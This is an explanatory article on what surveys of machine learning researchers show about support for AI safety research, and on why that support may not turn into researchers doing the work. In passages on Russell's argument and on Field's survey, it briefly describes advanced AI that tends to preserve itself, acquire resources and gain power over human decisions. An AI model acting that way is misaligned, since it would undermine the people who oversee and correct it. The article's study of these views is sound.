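# What machine learning researchers think of AI safety research, and what decides whether they take it up

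## The surveys, the field surveyed and the terms used

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It produced the chatbots, image generators and coding assistants that most people now call AI. AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks of such systems rather than to make them more capable. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In each round, it asked published machine learning researchers how much priority society should give to safety research.

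*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that 70% of the researchers who answered its 2023 survey wanted more AI safety research. Yet safety makes up only a few percent of what the field publishes. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) put it at 2% of AI research, according to Semafor's 2024 news report *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. A later count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, found that safety made up 4.2% of the papers accepted by three leading conferences from 2019 through 2026, with the yearly share reaching 8.3% in 2026. These figures don't contradict each other, since researchers can want more safety research without doing it themselves. But the gap is large, and any explanation of it has to begin with how people in this field earn a living and a reputation.

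### Machine learning as a profession

Machine learning researchers publish their important results mainly at a few large annual conferences, rather than in journals as in most sciences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and AAAI, which is named after the association that runs it. A NeurIPS paper reports finished work in eight to ten dense pages plus appendices, and usually no journal version follows. Journals such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) publish a much smaller share of the field's papers.

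Authors submit papers to a conference by a fixed deadline and leave their names off. The organisers send each paper to several reviewers, typically three or four, most of them working researchers who often have submissions of their own in the same round. The reviewers, who also stay anonymous, score the paper on whether it is sound, new, clear and significant. The authors write a reply, and a more senior researcher weighs the scores and recommends a decision. Conferences typically reject about three in four submissions, and the authors revise them and try the next conference a few months later. Many authors also post a paper online before submitting it, so reviewers have little control over who can read it, but they do control whether it counts as a conference publication.

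A paper at one of these venues counts for a great deal. Applicants for doctoral places at strong departments often have one already. Doctoral students need several to compete for a university post or a job in a company's research laboratory, and junior professors need more for promotion. Citations (the number of later papers that refer to a paper) are a rough public measure of how much interest it has drawn from other researchers. Prestige means the standing among peers that a researcher gains from publications, citations, prizes and posts. It tends to bring better students, grants and salary offers, so it is hard to separate from money as a motive.

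A project can easily take half a year, and a doctorate has room for only a handful. Choosing a topic is therefore partly a bet on what the three or four strangers who review the paper will think of it. They judge it by professional norms, which are a field's shared expectations about what counts as good work. Members of the field enforce these norms through review, hiring and reputation. For example, reviewers expect a paper with a new method to compare it with earlier methods on a public benchmark, a standard test that yields a score, and are likely to ask for the comparison if it is missing. People often follow such norms without thinking of reward, because they learned that this is what a paper looks like.

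### What counts as safety research

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* notes that AI safety research has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading paper repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs to it, so ETO had to write its own definition before it could count anything. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract. ESPAI respondents were given yet another definition, so the 70% and the few percent don't refer to exactly the same body of work.

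AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the ESPAI definition of AI safety research in full. It covers any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving what the systems can do. The research must also reduce risk "beyond what is already accomplished for those goals by increasing AI system capabilities". This condition matters because more capable systems are often safer. A self-driving car that recognises pedestrians more reliably hits fewer of them, so without the condition a good part of ordinary computer vision could count as safety research.

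Respondents then saw examples of what the term might include:

- work that makes machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, where the purpose is safety and robustness and not capability;
- research on long-term existential risks from AI, which means risks to the survival or the long-run future of humanity;
- formal verification for AI, that is, mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification;
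- policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI.

In 2023, some respondents saw one more example: methods to identify, measure and mitigate biases in AI models so that decisions are fair. The two versions were otherwise identical, and Grace and colleagues pooled the answers.

This covers a wide range of concerns, including those of a researcher who audits hiring software for bias, one who worries about human extinction, and a policy scholar who has never trained a model. When a respondent asks for more safety research, readers can't tell from that answer alone which of these concerns the respondent had in mind.

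Capabilities research, by contrast, aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more. Both kinds of research are defined by their aims, which are hard to infer from a paper. The standard example of this difficulty is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Researchers with safety motives did much of the early work on it, and it then helped to make chatbots useful enough to sell. Two co-authors of a paper in this area could sincerely disagree about whether their work was safety or capabilities research.

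Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. ESPAI's separate questions about alignment open with an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell is concerned about a system that is very good at choosing actions that score well on its objective, rather than about machines becoming conscious. He argues that the objective may not match human values, which are hard to define. He adds that a sufficiently capable system will tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

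In mathematical terms, suppose the system controls *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Nothing in the objective keeps the remaining variables at sensible values, and the optimiser will often push them to extremes if this improves the score even slightly. In an invented example, a traffic-light controller's objective includes only the time that drivers spend waiting. Pedestrians' waiting time is left out, so the best-scoring solution may be never to let them cross. Russell's own comparison is with King Midas, whose wish was granted exactly as he stated it.

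After presenting the argument, AI Impacts asked respondents three questions. The first was whether the argument points at an important problem, with answers ranging from "No, not a real problem" to "Yes, among the most important problems in the field". The other two were how valuable it is to work on this problem today and how hard the problem is, both compared with other problems in AI.

### The survey and the priority question

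AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the survey rounds and the number of respondents in each. Invitations for the two early rounds went to authors at two conferences. From 2023 they also went to authors at ICLR, AAAI, JMLR and IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence), making six venues in all.

| Round | Venues | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 |
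| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 |
| 2024 | the same six | 1,580 |

AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Even the newest figures therefore describe opinion from almost two years ago.

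AI Impacts shows many of its questions to only a random part of the sample, so that it can ask more questions without making the survey longer. This is why only 1,329 of the 2,778 respondents answered the priority question in 2023. The smaller number doesn't mean that half of them skipped the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that questions are assigned at random, so the 1,329 are a random sample of all respondents.

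The priority question comes right after the definition of safety research: "How much should society prioritize AI safety research ..." Respondents choose from "much less", "less", "about the same", "more" and "much more".

The question is about what society should do, including governments, companies and funders, rather than about the respondent's own work. Respondents don't have to say which other research should shrink. They answer relative to the present level of safety research, which AI Impacts doesn't state, so each has to guess it. Someone who thinks safety gets 1% of the field's effort and should get 2% can answer "more", and so can someone who wants 30%. The baseline also changes over time. If a researcher had wanted 5% all along and safety's share had grown from 1% to 5% between two rounds, their correct answer would have changed from "more" to "about the same" even though their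 view hadn't. If the share of people answering "more" stays steady while safety research grows, it could therefore be because respondents want more than they used to, or because few of them noticed the growth.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts had 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 bounced or failed. It calculated a response rate of 15% by dividing the 2,778 people who answered at least one question by the 18,459 working addresses. Dividing by all the addresses gives just under 14%. Before the main mailing, the team ran a small trial in which it offered payment to one random group of 1,003 people and none to another of the same size. After comparing the two groups, it offered everyone $50.

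Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. If *r* is the response rate, *a* is the share of respondents who hold some view and *s* is the share of non-respondents who hold it, the survey overstates the view by (1 − *r*) × (*a* − *s*). A low response rate therefore leaves more room for error, but the error is zero at any response rate if both groups hold the view equally often. Suppose the response rate is 15%, and 70% of respondents hold the view but only 40% of non-respondents do. The survey then overstates support by 0.85 × 30, or about 25 percentage points, and the true figure for everyone invited is about 45%. The 40% is made up, because nobody observes the real figure directly.

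AI Impacts treats unit non-response, where someone never takes part in the survey, separately from item non-response, where someone starts but skips a question or quits partway. The survey team can measure item non-response from its own records, but it has much less information about people who never reply.

### Believing in the risk, approving of the research and doing it

A researcher can think AI dangerous, want more safety research, and work on it, and none of these brings the others along with it.

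Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred may still think far too few people study it, and answer "much more". Someone else may think the danger severe but have little hope for research, either because the problem looks unsolvable in time or because law or slower development looks like a better remedy. A specialist in protein models can sincerely want more alignment research but think others should do it, just as many people want more nurses without considering nursing themselves. Other people study how neural networks work inside because they find the problem interesting or because a laboratory is hiring for it, and give little thought to catastrophe.

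ESPAI has separate questions on belief in the risk, including one on the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The priority question covers approval. The question closest to uptake, meaning researchers actually working on safety topics, is the one on how valuable alignment work is today compared with other problems in AI. A researcher choosing a next project makes roughly that comparison, but also has to consider reviewers, a supervisor and a salary, which the survey question leaves out. None of the 2023 results that AI Impacts lists concerns whether respondents would take up safety work themselves, so evidence on uptake has to come from elsewhere, mostly from the papers researchers publish and the jobs they accept.

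## The case that most researchers support safety research

The case for broad support rests mainly on repeated surveys. Between 2016 and 2024, survey teams asked published machine learning researchers five times whether safety should get more priority than it had at the time. About half said yes in 2016, and about seven in ten did in each of the four later surveys. AI Impacts ran four of the surveys. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran the other in 2019, using their own question, and reported it in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

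| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | "More" or "much more" | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 49% | ±5.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 | 68% | ±4.0 |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 | 69% | ±3.3 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 (1,329 on this question) | 70% | ±2.5 |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 72% | ±2.2 |

The last column shows how far chance alone could plausibly move each figure in either direction. An odd phrase, a news story that week or an unusual group of respondents can skew one survey, but accidents like these seem less likely to produce four results as close as 68%, 69%, 70% and 72%. A bias that pushed every survey the same way could still do so, so it matters how each team worded the question and whom they asked.

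### How the teams asked

AI Impacts and its academic collaborators ran the 2016 round among people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015. They reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. For the safety result, AI Impacts gives 49% when it compares the rounds, while Zhang and colleagues cite 47% from the version published in a journal in 2018.

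Both figures describe the same people's answers. The two-point gap amounts to about seven of the 352 respondents, or fewer if only part of the sample saw the question. Rounding each answer category before adding them up, or changing the rule for dropping incomplete responses, can produce a gap of this size. AI Impacts has revised old results for such reasons before. The 2022 respondents' combined forecast for human-level AI moved from 2059 to 2060 after Grace and colleagues changed some code and cleaned the data again. Something similar is the most likely explanation here. For anyone arguing that support has grown, 49% is the cautious choice because it makes the later rise slightly smaller.

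For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 completed at least part of the questionnaire. Most of the people they contacted came from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, but they also recontacted a group who had taken part in the 2016 survey.

Zhang and colleagues asked, "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?", and offered the same five answers as ESPAI. After talking to researchers who work on safety, they had rewritten the definition of AI safety to mean making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". This is easier to support than ESPAI's definition, since it doesn't mention existential risk and few engineers would object to robust and trustworthy systems. It also omits ESPAI's condition that the work must reduce risk beyond what better capabilities already achieve.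 Zhang and colleagues warned that the change in definition might account for the difference between their 68% and the 2016 result.

This survey also isn't fully independent of ESPAI. Zhang and Dafoe co-wrote both the 2016 and 2019 studies, and Grace led all four ESPAI rounds. The five surveys therefore share some people, methods and assumptions about which conferences to sample. They are better evidence that the answer holds over time and when the question is reworded than that unconnected teams would all get the same answer.

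Zhang and colleagues also measured how well respondents knew the subject, which AI Impacts' headline figures don't show. They asked people to rate their familiarity with AI safety from "not familiar at all" (hearing of it for the first time) to "very familiar" (having worked on it). Only 3% chose the bottom of the scale and 15% the top, with the average in the moderate range. Safety specialists favoring their own field therefore don't explain the majority. Even if all of the 15% were among the 68% who wanted safety to get more priority, the other 53 percentage points would have to come from the remaining 85% of respondents, so at least 62% of the people who hadn't worked on safety wanted it to get more priority.

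The same survey has some evidence that support for safety research goes along with other commitments. Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning serious discussion of a paper's ethical implications before it comes out. This would be a nuisance in a field where rival groups race to post results first, but 59% agreed, and respondents who gave safety a higher priority were more likely to agree. If people had ticked "more" without thinking, the two answers should have been only weakly related. It's still possible that some respondents wanted to look responsible on both questions, and neither answer required anything of them at the time.

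AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey from 12 June to 3 August, using the same wording and the same two conferences as in 2016. The comparison between these two surveys is the cleanest in the series because it avoids the changed definition that complicates the 2019 result. Support rose from 49% to 69%. The 2022 survey closed almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a majority already supported safety research before the public began to argue about chatbots.

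Support also grew stronger. By AI Impacts' count, about one respondent in seven chose "much more" in 2016, and about a third did in later rounds. Subtracting these from the totals leaves roughly 35% for "more" in both 2016 and 2022. Nearly all of the net growth was therefore in "much more", while the share choosing "about the same" or less fell from about half to less than a third. Individual opinions may still have shifted only slightly. If some people moved from "about the same" to "more" while similar numbers moved from "more" to "much more", the totals would be the same as if people had moved straight from "about the same" to "much more". Comparing rounds can't show which happened, because most respondents in 2022 were different people from those in 2016.

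### Changes of venue and wording

In 2023, AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six, which could have made the results harder to compare with those from 2022. Researchers at AAAI or IJCAI, where more of the work falls outside deep learning, might have had different views on safety from those at NeurIPS. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the four new venues with those from the original two and found that their opinions were similar. Support for safety research was 70%, one percentage point higher than in 2022.

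In 2023, only some respondents saw the extra example about bias in AI models, which created a small experiment on wording. The longer list did not attract noticeably more support, even though many researchers regard fairness as a more concrete and respectable concern than extinction. Grace and colleagues found that the two groups' average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. If the added example had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in more than half of such experiments (p = 0.564).

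This is decent evidence that the majority doesn't depend on whether the definition names fairness. It is weaker evidence about definitions in general, because the old list already included policy research on the public benefits of AI, and a respondent who cares about fairness could easily have counted it under that. Limiting the list to existential risk would have been a harder test, and respondents were less positive about the value of alignment work when AI Impacts asked about it separately.

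For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited authors who had published at the six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, it sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 for the analysis. Of the respondents, 72% wanted more or much more safety research, only two percentage points above the previous high.

### What chance can and can't explain

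The margins in the table come from a standard formula. If a share *p* of *n* respondents give some answer, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For the 2023 priority question, *p* is 0.70 and *n* is 1,329. The part under the root is 0.21 divided by 1,329, or about 0.000158. Its square root is 0.0126, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. If the respondents were a random draw from all the authors AI Impacts could have reached, the figure for the whole group would probably lie between 67.5% and 72.5%. The calculation doesn't account for any differences between people who replied and people who chose not to.

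The table's margins for the other surveys are calculated as if every respondent answered the question. AI Impacts often shows a question to only part of its sample, so its margins are minimums.

Measured support rose from 69% in 2022 to 70% and then to 72% in 2024, but the rise could easily be noise. The margin of error on the three-point difference between the 2022 and 2024 surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, √(3.3² + 2.2²), or about four points, even on the generous assumption that everyone answered. These data therefore don't establish that support is still climbing.

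Chance can't plausibly explain the 20-point rise between 2016 and 2022. The margin of error on that difference is about six points if everyone answered the question. Even if only 100 people answered it in 2016 and 200 in 2022, which would be very few for these surveys, the margin would be about 12 points.

In these figures, support makes one large jump and then levels off, but it's less clear when the jump happened. If the 2019 wording made little difference, nearly all of the rise came before the autumn of that year, which would matter for any attempt to credit it to a particular event or endorsement. If the friendlier definition inflated the 2019 result by about ten points, a good part of the rise came between 2019 and 2022. The closeness of 68% and 69% favours the earlier date, but two different questions can produce similar numbers by accident.

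### Support held steady while other opinions moved

Support for prioritizing safety research has mostly not risen and fallen with respondents' forecasts, which suggests that it reflects more than fear of AI. Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023. Support for safety research rose by one percentage point. Over the same fourteen months, the combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, with no visible effect on that support.

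In the next round, the results moved in the other direction. According to Portfolio, the median respondent's probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, on the most general version of that question. The forecast for human-level AI moved another five years earlier, to 2042. Support for safety research rose by two points, a change small enough to be noise.

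The longer comparison is rougher but suggests the same conclusion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 5% as the median probability that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, and Grace and colleagues found 5% again in 2023. During that period, support for safety research grew by about 20 points. These medians are a blunt measure, since people like round numbers and a group can become much more worried before its median moves from 5%. Still, there's no sign that support grew because researchers had come to expect catastrophe much more than before. It seems more likely that they came to see safety research as a reasonable response to risks they had already acknowledged.

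Optimists about AI support safety research too. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and 70% wanted more safety research. Because these shares add up to 138%, at least 38% of respondents must have held both views, which is more than half of those who wanted more safety research. Someone can hold both views, just as they can expect a new drug to do far more good than harm and still want more people testing it for side effects.

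The variety of risks that worried respondents also helps explain why the majority is so large. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 86% said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening inequality. A respondent needs only one of these worries to want more research on reducing AI's risks. Those who believe the support is real can fairly say that it doesn't depend on persuading researchers that AI might cause human extinction.

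### Wanting safety research without wanting a slowdown

The 70% figure doesn't measure support for slowing AI down, which ESPAI covers in a separate question. That question is about which speed of worldwide AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most hopeful for humanity. Respondents are told to assume that any change in speed affects all projects equally, which removes the common objection that less careful rivals would catch up during a slowdown. Their answers should therefore be closer to what they think of the pace itself.

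Researchers were split on how fast AI should progress. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 4.8% preferred much slower progress, 29.9% somewhat slower, 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% somewhat faster and 15.6% much faster. Slightly more people wanted AI to speed up (38%) than to slow down (35%). Portfolio reports that in 2024 the two sides were level at 34% each, with 29% preferring the current speed.

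The share who wanted slower progress barely changed between the two years, but support for "much slower" grew from about 5% to 9%, while "somewhat slower" must have fallen from 30% to about 25%. The growth in "much slower" is larger than chance would normally produce if at least about 300 people answered the question in each round.

Many researchers who want more safety research do not want AI progress to slow down. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted more safety research and 65% preferred progress at the current speed or faster, so at least 35% held both views. That is at least half of those who wanted more safety research. The 2024 figures give almost the same minimum. These minimums assume that everyone who wanted a slowdown also wanted more safety research, so the true overlap is probably larger.

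Such a respondent may think that AI will cure diseases and that people will die if it is delayed, and want more safety research so that fast progress goes well. Another may doubt that slowing down would help, believing that nobody can solve the safety problems of systems that don't exist yet. A third may build AI for a living and favor safety research out of self-interest, since it means more grants and papers, whereas a slowdown would threaten their own projects. The survey answers are consistent with all three explanations.

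Newer polls hint that opinion on the pace of AI progress has changed since December 2024, but they don't settle the matter. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes an online survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% of them thought that developers should slow work on the most advanced systems. The margin of error for such a small sample is between nine and ten points, so the result is compatible with no change from the 34% in ESPAI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll with two answers added together. Both reports concern frontier systems, while ESPAI asks about global AI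 progress as a whole, and a researcher may want the largest laboratories to slow down without wanting the rest of the field to do so.

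## The case that this support is thin

People who doubt that the support is strong can cite the same surveys. On the priority question, respondents can ask for more safety research without giving anything up, but two of the three alignment questions require them to compare alignment with other problems in AI. Most respondents took alignment seriously, but they didn't generally rate work on it above work on other problems.

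### The alignment questions

Respondents first read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument, which warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 41% called the problem he describes very important and 13% put it among the most important in the field. The other 46% chose one of the three lower answers, from "moderately important" to "not a real problem". The problem seemed harder than others in AI to 36% of respondents and much harder to 21%, while 43% thought it equally hard or easier. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

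The 2022 answers had the same pattern. Respondents rated the alignment problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents had in 2016, but they still didn't rate it above other topics as something to work on now.

This result is a reason not to take the 70% majority at face value, partly because the set-up favours alignment. Respondents had just read a summary of a well-known computer scientist's case for the problem, and no case against it. If the summary swayed anyone, it probably raised the ratings.

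There are two reasons not to read too much into this comparison, though. Most researchers chose their own topics because they thought them worthwhile, and those are the "other problems in AI" they know best. A computer vision specialist who rates alignment as equal to their usual work may therefore think highly of alignment. The survey also has no matching question about robotics or fairness, so it's unclear whether any outside topic would have been rated higher.

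"Valuable" can also mean two things. If respondents mean that one more year of work on alignment is worth the same as one more year on anything else, there is no reason to move people to alignment, and those who want more safety research would have to want other kinds of it. If they mean that the two problems matter equally as a whole, and far fewer people work on alignment, then moving some people there makes sense. The second reading fits the 70% much better, but we can't tell from the published answers which one respondents meant.

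### How a problem can be important but not worth working on

In a 1986 talk on how scientists do great work, the mathematician Richard Hamming noted that nobody at Bell Labs, where he had worked, studied time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Solving any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but nobody had a way to begin. Hamming concluded that a problem becomes important only when somebody has a reasonable attack on it, however large the consequences of solving it would be.

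ESPAI respondents seem to have used "important" in the ordinary sense, to mean that a problem has large consequences. Hamming's condition would then affect their answers about the value of working on the problem instead. Someone can consistently believe that alignment is very important and unusually hard, see no promising way to attack it, and say that other work is a better use of this year.

The value of one more year of work on a problem is roughly *S* × Δ*p*, where *S* is the value of a solution and Δ*p* is how much the year raises the chance of finding one. In an invented example, a solution to alignment is worth twenty times as much as a solution to a machine translation problem, but a year's work raises the chance of solving alignment by only a fortieth as much. The year on alignment is then worth half as much as the year on translation.

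The usual reply is that Δ*p* depends on how many people already work on the problem. Suppose the factor of one fortieth applies when both problems have the same number of researchers, *n*, and progress grows with the logarithm of *n*, which is a common way to model diminishing returns. The next researcher's contribution is then proportional to 1/*n*. With 100 people on alignment and 4,000 on translation, the smaller group makes the next person's contribution to alignment forty times larger relative to translation. This cancels the factor of one fortieth, so the year on alignment is worth twenty times as much after all.

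Nobody knows the real numbers, and the logarithm may be the wrong curve for a very young problem. If nobody has found a foothold, a hundred people may achieve as little as one, which is exactly Hamming's worry. But somebody has to find the foothold, and early work is often how it happens. Neural networks are the field's own example. Much of the field thought little of them in the 1990s and early 2000s, and the few groups that persisted had methods ready when more data and faster computers arrived. (This is also a flattering example, since few people remember the unfashionable bets that failed.)

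Expectations about when and how human-level AI will arrive also matter. A researcher who expects it decades from now, from methods nobody has invented yet, may think that alignment work on today's models will be out of date by then, which is much less of a concern for someone who expects it soon and from today's methods. If this were the main reason the value ratings are down, they should have risen noticeably after the combined forecast for human-level AI moved thirteen years closer between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues describe the pattern as the same in both years, so doubts about tractability or attachment to one's own topic probably matter as well.

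### What researchers name without a prompt

AI researchers rarely mention alignment or extinction when asked to describe their main worry about AI in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a University College London team ran in June and July 2024, following the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. It asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, up to three per answer.

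Only 3.4% of the answers, about 126 people, mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% leaves out some closely related worries. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, as well as advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Because one answer could fall into several categories, the five together cover between 4% and 12% of respondents. This range is fairer to compare with the alignment questions in ESPAI than the 3% in the team's abstract, though it is still a small minority.

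No other concern got a large share either. Algorithmic bias came to 4.5% and privacy to 4.0%, level with alignment and control. If 3.4% makes existential risk a fringe concern, then 4.5% nearly makes bias one too, and it would be odd to conclude that AI researchers don't care about bias.

An open question that allows one answer records only each person's top concern, whereas a direct question has people respond to a concern the survey team has named. A researcher might give human extinction a 5% chance, the median in ESPAI's 2023 round, and be nearly certain that AI will flood elections with fake videos. Asked for one worry, this researcher may well write "misinformation". They would then count towards both the alarming ESPAI figures and the 97% who didn't mention existential risk, without having changed their mind. Karanam, a member of the London team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned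 about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not. That goes further than the data, which show only that few researchers put this threat first.

Even when prompted with a list of scenarios, researchers don't rank misaligned AI near the top of their concerns. AI Impacts listed eleven scenarios in its 2023 survey. When Grace and colleagues ordered them by concern, a powerful system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" came seventh, and systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing the human role in decisions came tenth. Respondents were more concerned about dictators using AI, inequality and bias. The two surveys therefore rank researchers' worries in a fairly similar order, and differ mainly in the level of concern they measured.

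O'Donovan and colleagues blame ESPAI's wording for part of the difference. They object that an organisation focused on existential risk asked researchers for the probability of extinction, which leaves little room for other ways of thinking about harm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the 2023 round for a similar reason. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

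There's good evidence that answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues themselves cite two relevant studies. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI in different ways and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. Michael and colleagues (2022) asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. In ESPAI's round of the same year, a majority put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 5% or more. The two surveys sampled different groups of researchers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

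The open-ended question isn't neutral either. The London team asked it in an election summer, which may have led more people to name misinformation. Still, it's probably the better guide to what researchers will work on, because they have room for only one or two projects at a time. What they put first therefore matters more than what they agree is concerning when a survey reminds them of it.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that these worries vary with views of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. About half of respondents (51%) thought AGI inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who didn't think it inevitable were more likely to name hype (10% compared with 2%).

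### How much of the scepticism is unfamiliarity

Many researchers think people worry about AI largely because they misunderstand AI research. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far such misunderstandings explained people's concerns about future AI risks. In total, 55% said "to a large extent" (44%) or "almost entirely" (11%), down slightly from 59% in 2022. About one in six said "not much" or "hardly at all".

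Taken with the priority question, this means that at least a quarter of researchers both wanted more safety research and thought that misunderstanding explained most of the concern about AI's future risks. AI Impacts didn't specify whose concerns it meant, and Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of the general public. A researcher can dismiss the fears in Terminator films and still want more people to study how models fail. But a field with this outlook is unlikely to change its research topics soon.

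Safety researchers often make the opposite accusation, that sceptics haven't read the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 people with machine learning experience how well they knew four ideas from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Another was scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

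| Concept | Area | Had at most heard of it: everyone | Academics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | Safety | 33% | 30% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Safety | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Safety | 77% | 80% |

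Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

The table shows that most respondents knew little of the specialist vocabulary, but 43% also barely knew the term "empirical risk minimization". This is a basic idea in machine learning theory, and it means choosing the model that makes the fewest or smallest errors on the training data. Knowing a term is also a poor test of whether someone has met the idea. While 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

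Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting it. People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Squared, that means familiarity is associated with only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The link looks stronger for scalable oversight. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

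But about 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the same fellowship that funded the study. They know these terms from their work, which they presumably chose because they were concerned. They could make up as much as two-fifths of the 23% who knew scalable oversight well.

A small experiment in the survey bears on this more directly. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, including Russell's essay on alignment and a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and measured opinions before and after. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes' reading is a weak intervention, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. Even so, if sceptics doubted the argument only because they hadn't come across it, Russell's essay should have changed their opinions more.

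Field's other results strongly suggest that this support is thin. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were overstated and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth of the sample must have believed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

### The sceptics' reasons

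Yann LeCun, who became the first director of Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013 and shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is probably the best-known sceptic. Field cites him as putting the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe below 1%. LeCun has long argued that humans have an urge to dominate because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it. He expects engineers to choose what AI systems aim for, and to make the systems safe by building them, testing them and fixing what breaks. He compares this to jet engines, which nobody could have made reliable before they existed.

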